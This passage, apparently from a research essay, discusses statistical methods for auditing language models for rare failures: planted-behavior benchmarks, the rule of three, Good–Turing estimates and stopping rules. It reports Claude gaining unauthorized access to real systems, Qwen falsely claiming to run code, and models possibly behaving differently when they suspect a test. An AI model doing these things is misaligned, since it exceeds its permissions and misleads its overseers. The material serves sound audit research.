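Judging is also easier in these tests than in a real audit. The judge only has to match a guess to a known description, whereas a reviewer in a real audit has to decide whether a strange report describes a failure at all. This probably inflates the success rates. But the judge can also be too strict for an open search, since it rejects guesses that are too vague. A developer would want to know that a model behaves oddly around animal welfare, even if the auditor hadn't worked out the exact rule.

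AuditBench's behaviors are also much easier to trigger than the rare ones in the worked audit. An agent could get 1,000 responses from ten large batches with one of AuditBench's tools. In the worked audit, 1,000 ordinary responses would have a 1% chance of showing the scattered behavior and a 0.6% chance of showing the clustered one. AuditBench therefore mostly tests whether an agent can recognize and describe behaviors that a moderate search can reach. Sheshadri and colleagues also adjusted their tools using 12 of the 56 models and included those models in the results, which may slightly overstate the tools' performance.

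### A fairer test

A fairer test would include models with nothing planted, to measure false alarms. Google DeepMind did something similar when it gave its agent two identical models to compare. Other models in the test would have several planted behaviors, some clustered and some scattered, at rates from perhaps 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The auditor wouldn't know how many behaviors each model had, if any.

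Researchers would plant behaviors in several ways and test the search strategies on different models from those used to develop the tools. Every strategy would get the same number of responses from the target, and one strategy would be plain random sampling from realistic prompts. Auditors would lose points for wrong reports and gain points for unplanted failures that the researchers could reproduce. The test would also include natural behaviors that people had already found, such as Qwen's false claims about running code, to check whether the best strategy on planted behaviors also does well on natural ones.

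Comparing search strategies on rare behaviors would take many responses. In the worked audit, random sampling has a 45% chance of finding the clustered behavior, and perfectly even coverage has a 51% chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,100 audits with each strategy, or 220 million responses in total. Using half of the budget to follow a correct hunch raises the chance from 45% to 96%, a difference large enough to detect with about 15 audits per strategy.

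Planting 20 clustered behaviors in each model would give 20 results per audit and could reduce the number of audits from 1,100 to about 55. But the behaviors would have to be independent of one another, and planting even one can have side effects, as the made-up user messages in AuditBench show.

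## When to stop and what a clean audit shows

Unlike researchers who plant behaviors in a model, the auditor of a real model doesn't know what a search has missed and has to estimate it from the responses already collected.

### When nothing turns up

In the worked audit, the common behavior would appear about 100 times. Suppose the auditor sets it aside and finds nothing else in n = 100,000 responses. If all other failures together have a rate of p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

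(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Here the upper limit is 3 in 100,000. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one audit in 20 would find nothing. The probability that the rate is below this limit also depends on how likely failures were in the first place, so it is not necessarily 95%.

A rate of 3 in 100,000 means 30,000 failures in a billion responses. A model that gives ten million responses a day reaches a billion in 100 days. The two rare behaviors in the worked audit have a combined rate of 1.6 in 100,000. About one audit in five would miss both, and users would then see about 16,000 failures per billion responses. The auditor would need a billion clean responses to lower the upper limit to three failures per billion.

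The limit is higher if the judge misses failures. If the judge catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6 in 100,000. Sampling the same prompts repeatedly can also raise the limit. If the auditor drew 100 responses from each of 1,000 prompts, the sample would cover only 1,000 contexts, so the limit for a behavior that depends on the prompt could be as high as 3 in 1,000.

A developer could also repeat the audit until one comes back clean. At a true rate of 3 in 100,000, each audit has a 5% chance of finding nothing, so 14 attempts have a 51% chance of at least one clean result. An audit report should therefore mention any earlier attempts.

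### Testing as species discovery

The rule of three uses only the number of failures, which is zero. An auditor can also learn from how often the responses still show new behavior of any kind. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, took the statistics for this from ecology. An ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest will have many specimens of some species, one of others, and none of the rest. The number of species caught only once is the best guide to how many are missing. In software testing, each input is a specimen, and its species might be the path it takes through the code.

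Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out the central estimate during the Second World War, while breaking the German navy's Enigma messages. Part of each key was a group of three letters from a codebook, and Turing wanted to know how likely the next message was to use a group that hadn't appeared before.

The reasoning is simple. Take one response out of the sample and ask whether its kind of behavior appears anywhere else. If it doesn't, that response would have been a discovery to someone who had seen all the others. A kind that appears exactly once is a singleton. If there are f₁ singletons among n responses, then f₁ of the n responses would have been discoveries, so the chance that the next response is one should be about

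f₁ / n

If kind i has probability pᵢ, the expected number of singletons (kinds seen exactly once) in n responses is the sum of npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all kinds. Dividing by n gives the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the chance that the nth response belongs to a kind not seen in the first n − 1. For a large sample, this is almost the same as the chance that the next response will be a new kind.

The Fuzzing Book checks this Good–Turing estimate on a simulated codebook. In 2,000 messages, 802 letter groups appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next message would use a new group was 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a group that had not appeared in the first 2,000.

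Suppose the auditor in the worked audit sorts everything unusual in the 100,000 responses into 40 kinds of behavior, most of them harmless, and 6 of these kinds appear only once. The chance that the next response shows a new kind is then about 6 in 100,000, and the auditor should expect to read about 16,700 more responses before finding one. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 6 kinds, and the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 13 in 100,000.

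The estimate is much steadier than the obvious alternative, the time since the last discovery. Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, an image library. Between 12 and 24 hours, the number of singletons fell from 447 to 95 while the number of inputs doubled, so the estimated chance of a new path fell from 7 in a million to 0.8 in a million. Yet the time since the last new path also fell, from 18 minutes to 31 seconds, which looks like faster progress.

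### How many kinds are left

A low chance of finding something new could mean that few kinds are left or that many very rare ones are. The biostatistician Anne Chao devised an estimate of the number of unseen kinds, which also uses f₂, the number of kinds that appear exactly twice:

unseen kinds ≈ f₁² / (2f₂)

If f₂ is zero, the formula becomes f₁(f₁ − 1) / 2. With six singletons, the result depends heavily on f₂:

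| Kinds that appear twice | Estimated unseen kinds | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.5 | 44.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 49 |
| 1 | 18 | 58 |
| 0 | 15 | 55 |

A reviewer who merges or splits a couple of kinds could therefore double the estimate. The estimate is also closer to a minimum than to a best guess. It is accurate if the unseen kinds are about as common as the ones that appeared once or twice, but there could be any number of much rarer kinds that the sample missed.

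A related formula predicts what a larger sample would find. If u is the estimated number of unseen kinds, then m more responses should reveal about

u × [1 − (1 − f₁ / (nu + f₁))ᵐ]

With f₂ = 4, another 100,000 responses should reveal about three new kinds. The auditor can weigh that against the cost of collecting and judging the responses.

In one of The Fuzzing Book's examples, 200,000 inputs reached 66 different sets of lines in a program. Chao's formula gave an estimated total of 73.2, and 200,000 more inputs brought the count to 72. The estimates for libjpeg-turbo were less accurate. After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, and the formula implied a total of about 6,370. After 24 hours, the implied total was about 5,200, so AFL seemed to have found 98% of all paths. Over the next six days, AFL found almost 300 more, nearly three times as many as the formula had implied were left.

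### From new behavior to new failures

For a program that has never crashed, the chance of a new kind of behavior is also an upper limit on the residual risk, the chance that the next input causes a crash. The Fuzzing Book sketches a proof that splits every path into two kinds, one for inputs that crash the program and one for inputs that don't. Since nothing has crashed, all the crashing kinds are still unseen, and so are some harmless ones, so the next input is at least as likely to belong to an unseen kind as to cause a crash. The split doesn't change the number of singletons, so the tester can calculate the limit from the paths alone.

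This limit, the Good–Turing estimate, can be far too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, compared it with the actual chance of finding a bug in four programs. On average, the estimate was too high by a factor of about 125 in the best case and about 3,560 in the worst.

The proof works for a language model only if every failure counts as a new kind. A crash counts automatically, but a bad response counts only if the judge separates it from harmless ones. A judge that sorted responses by topic would group DeepSeek's Russian answer with other advice about lifeboats, and the number of singletons wouldn't change. The model must also behave the same way in use as in the audit, and the tested prompts must come from the same distribution as future ones, which old traffic can only approximate.

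If the judge recognizes every failure and has found none, the rule of three gives a tighter limit, 3 in 100,000 rather than 6 in 100,000. But with Good–Turing, the judge only has to notice that a response is unlike the others, and someone can decide later whether it is bad. Good–Turing therefore suits an untargeted search, and it also works for an audit that has already found some failures.

Behaviors may remain undiscovered even when the count of singletons is zero, so Lee and Böhme replace the zero with one. A more cautious auditor could never report an upper limit below 3/n, the value given by the rule of three.

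### Counting responses instead of kinds

Lee and Böhme also explain why Good–Turing often overestimates the chance of a discovery. When a single test covers many units of code, the estimate gives the expected number of new units per test, which can be much higher than the chance of finding any. In their example, a program has a large section that tests rarely enter. The 100th test is the first to enter it and reaches about 1,000 new units. The number of singletons jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate becomes 10.21, even though a probability can't exceed 1.

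They solve this by counting the tests that contain at least one singleton. The example has three such tests, so the estimate is 3%. They compared the two methods on eight programs, with 20 runs of 24 hours for each. The table shows how many minutes a tester would have run the fuzzer before the estimated chance of a discovery fell below a chosen threshold.

| Program | Threshold | Correct time | Counting tests | Good–Turing |
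|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite | 1 in 1,000 | 6 | 7 | 356 |
| FreeType | 1 in 10,000 | 93 | 92 | 355 |
| libjpeg | 1 in 1 million | 469 | 572 | 1,065 |
| libpng | 1 in 10 million | 292 | 539 | 565 |

The median error in the stopping time was 17% for the new method and 127% for Good–Turing, excluding one program on which both methods did badly.

An auditor can make the same correction, because one response can show several new behaviors. If the six singletons in the worked audit came from only three responses, the chance that the next response shows anything new would be about 3 in 100,000 instead of 6 in 100,000.

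### When the search learns from its finds

All of these estimates assume that every test comes from the same distribution. A coverage-guided fuzzer breaks this assumption because it builds new tests from its earlier finds, which makes some bugs easier to find over time. Böhme's 2018 experiments suggested that the estimates worked reasonably well anyway. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz concluded in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that the standard estimates are substantially too low for such fuzzers. An engineer who relied on them might stop testing orders of magnitude too early to reach the intended level of risk.

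They proposed two kinds of correction. One counts singletons only since the fuzzer last added a seed. The other averages separate estimates for each seed, weighted by how often the fuzzer picks it. When Lee and Böhme tested both on eight programs, the first was too low by a factor of about 2,600 on average, and the second was too high by a factor of about 70. Counting tests instead of units reduced the second error to a factor of about 33.

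Directed searches of language models have the same problem. Once a search has settled on one failure, it returns many versions of it and few singletons, so the auditor might conclude that there is little left to find in the whole model when this is true only of the area searched. The simplest solution is to calculate the estimates from a separate random sample. If half of the budget goes to directed search, the other 50,000 responses can still give an upper limit, although the rule of three then puts it at 6 in 100,000 instead of 3 in 100,000.

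### Why each discovery costs more than the last

When to stop also depends on how much computing power the next discovery would take. In *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (2020), Böhme and Falk analyzed fuzzing campaigns on almost 300 programs. Twice as many machines could find the same bugs in half the time, but finding more bugs in the same time took exponentially more machines, perhaps twice as many for each new bug.

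Larger audits can keep finding new failure modes if the ones that remain have very different rates. Suppose a model has two failure modes with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, two more between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million, and so on. An audit of a million responses would find roughly the first pair. The next pair would take 10 million responses, and the one after that 100 million. Chao's formula can't predict these later finds, because the rarer pairs don't affect the counts until the sample is large enough to include some of them.

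The result assumes that the tester keeps using the same fuzzer and that running many machines together wastes no effort. A different search method could find some of the remaining failures much sooner. The number of responses needed would also stop rising so steeply if the remaining failures all had similar rates, since a few times as many responses would then find nearly all of them. An auditor can check this by plotting the number of kinds of failure found against the logarithm of the number of responses. If the line is still straight at the end, finding each new kind will probably require multiplying the number of responses by about the same factor.

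### How the definition of a kind changes the answer

Good–Turing estimates depend on how finely the auditor divides behavior, as coverage figures depend on the choice of units. If every wording counted as its own kind of behavior, almost all 100,000 responses would be singletons, and the estimated chance that the next response is new would be close to 1. The estimate would be zero if all responses counted as one kind.

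Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) encountered this in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* when they estimated how many mathematical theorems language models can name. They asked each model 30,000 times for 20 theorems, checked the names against reference sites, and used a version of the Good–Turing method to predict how many more would appear in 100 times as many answers. They did this twice, first counting only results with "theorem" in the name and then also accepting lemmas, laws, formulas and similar results.

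| Model | "Theorem" only: seen | Estimated total | Wider definition: seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 974 | 2,410 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 1,266 | 1,703 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 2,289 | 2,645 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 162 | 203 |

The wider definition lowered the share already seen from 59% to 40% for ChatGPT-4o and raised it slightly for Llama. The two estimated totals for DeepSeek can't both be right, because the wider definition includes everything in the narrower one but has the lower total.

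Li and colleagues hid part of their data and predicted how many new theorems it contained. The predictions were close, but the tests extended the sample to at most four times its size, so they only weakly support predictions about 100 times as much data. Theorems are also easier to tell apart than model failures, because two names for the same theorem lead to the same web page, while auditors have no such reference for deciding whether two strange responses show the same failure.

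In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) use a stricter measure, the share of real use that falls into situations with fewer than a chosen number of examples. They tested it on data from wearable motion sensors and hospital records, not on language models. In one set of sensor data, they first defined a situation by the activity alone, such as walking, which gave 14 situations. Adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The blind-spot share rose each time, although the data stayed the same.

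With still finer definitions, about 95% of another set of sensor data fell into situations with fewer than five examples. The share was also about 95% for 275 hospital admissions grouped by diagnosis. Pal and colleagues take this match as a sign that the problem is general. But the exact agreement means little, because a different choice of categories would have changed either figure. Pal and colleagues also calculated the shares from raw frequencies, which assign zero probability to situations with no examples.

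An auditor should therefore decide what counts as one kind of behavior before looking at the results, and could report the estimate for both a coarse definition and a fine one.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts

An auditor who is worried about a particular behavior can get more information from each prompt by measuring its failure rate, even if that rate is tiny. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* uses the highest rates in a small test to predict the highest rate among many more prompts:

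1. For each prompt, estimate p, the probability that a response shows the behavior.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten prompts with the highest scores. Fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in real use, and convert the score back to a probability.

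The straight line means that the logarithm of p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the top 1 in 100 prompts fail at least once in a million responses, and the top 1 in 1,000 at least once in 1,000. Written as a power of ten, the failure rate's exponent has halved from −6 to −3. If it keeps halving, it will be −1.5 (a 3% failure rate) for the top 1 in 10,000 prompts and −0.75 (18%) for the top 1 in 100,000. Even if a test of 1,000 prompts produces hardly any failures, it can therefore be used to predict that some users will see the behavior often.

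In the main experiments, researchers tried to get Claude models to give instructions for making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure rate among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true rate 72% of the time, and 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. Forecasts of the chance that at least one response would show the behavior were off by a factor of about 20 on average, even with 1,000 prompts.

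Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which is easy to calculate but leaves out other wordings. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole responses and checked them for a key word. In 75% of cases, it correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time.

The method needs a description of the behavior, so it can't forecast an unknown one. It also needs failure rates that rise gradually from one prompt to the next. The clustered behavior in the worked audit occurs 30% of the time in its narrow context and never elsewhere, so a test of 1,000 prompts would probably find a rate of zero for every prompt, with no trend to extrapolate.

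### Whether a worse model would have passed

A clean audit is evidence of safety only to the extent that an unsafe model would have failed it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden problem, and that a model without one always passes. If a model with the problem would pass 20% of the time, a clean audit lowers the chance of a problem to about 2%. If such a model would pass 90% of the time, the chance falls only to about 9%.

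Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as of August, relies partly on its alignment assessment to argue that severe, widespread misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend.) For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, the report makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low, and warns that it may be "harder to find and more harmful than we expect". The distinction makes sense because even a modest sample will include a widespread behavior but can easily miss one confined to certain contexts.

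METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right to doubt this, the absence of alarming results is weak evidence of low risk, and it will be less reassuring for a more capable model.

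A search can also leave out the data that contains the problem. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic noticed the gap while gathering transcripts for METR. A calculation based on the original 141,000 transcripts could not have accounted for the missing ones.

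Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding all four is a useful check, but with so few incidents, a scan that caught only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of catching all four.

### A stopping rule

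No formula can say how much risk is acceptable, but an auditor can make most of the decisions before seeing any results:

1. Choose the highest failure rate that would be acceptable, and convert it into failures at the expected scale of use. A rate that is tolerable for odd metaphors may be far too high for dangerous advice.
2. Work out the size of the random sample. To bring the rule of three's limit down to a rate r with a judge that catches a share s of failures, the auditor needs 3/(sr) clean responses. For a limit of 3 in 100,000 and a judge that catches half, this is 200,000. If the budget is too small, the audit can't support the claim, and the developer will need other safeguards.
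3. Define what counts as a kind of behavior, and keep the random sample separate from any directed search.
4. Collect the whole sample. A long stretch without discoveries is not a reason to stop early, and neither is an estimate that briefly drops below the target, because these estimates rise and fall by chance.
5. Count the responses that contain at least one singleton, and divide n by that number to estimate how many more responses the next discovery will take. If that costs more than the discovery is likely to be worth, stop random sampling. Use what remains of the budget for a directed or more diverse search if there is a good reason to expect failures somewhere in particular.
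6. If the audit finds a serious failure, fix it and draw a new random sample. The old responses came from a different model, so they can't show that the fix worked or that it caused no new problems.

In the worked audit, if six responses contained singletons, the auditor would expect to need about 16,700 more responses to find the next new kind of behavior. An auditor who had found only harmless quirks might stop there, but one who had found a dangerous behavior among the six should probably continue, because the next new kind could be dangerous too.

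### What an audit report should state

Readers can't interpret "we found no serious problems" without knowing how hard the auditor looked. A useful report would include:

- **The sample.** The number of different prompts and the number of responses to each, where the prompts came from and when, and which uses, languages and tools they left out.
- **The search.** How much of the budget went to random sampling and how much to directed search, with separate results for each.
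- **The judge.** The share of known or planted failures that it caught, how many there were, and how closely they resembled the failures that matter most.
- **The discoveries.** The definition of a kind, the number of kinds found, and how many appeared once and twice.
- **The upper limit.** The highest failure rate compatible with the results, after allowing for the judge's misses, and the number of failures that this would mean in a billion uses.
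- **Signs that the model suspected a test.** How often it mentioned one, and whether it behaved differently when it did.
- **Earlier attempts.** Any previous audits of the model, and any changes to it since the auditor collected the responses.
- **Access and independence.** What the auditor could see, and who could change the report. Jurkovic and colleagues state that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but made no redactions.
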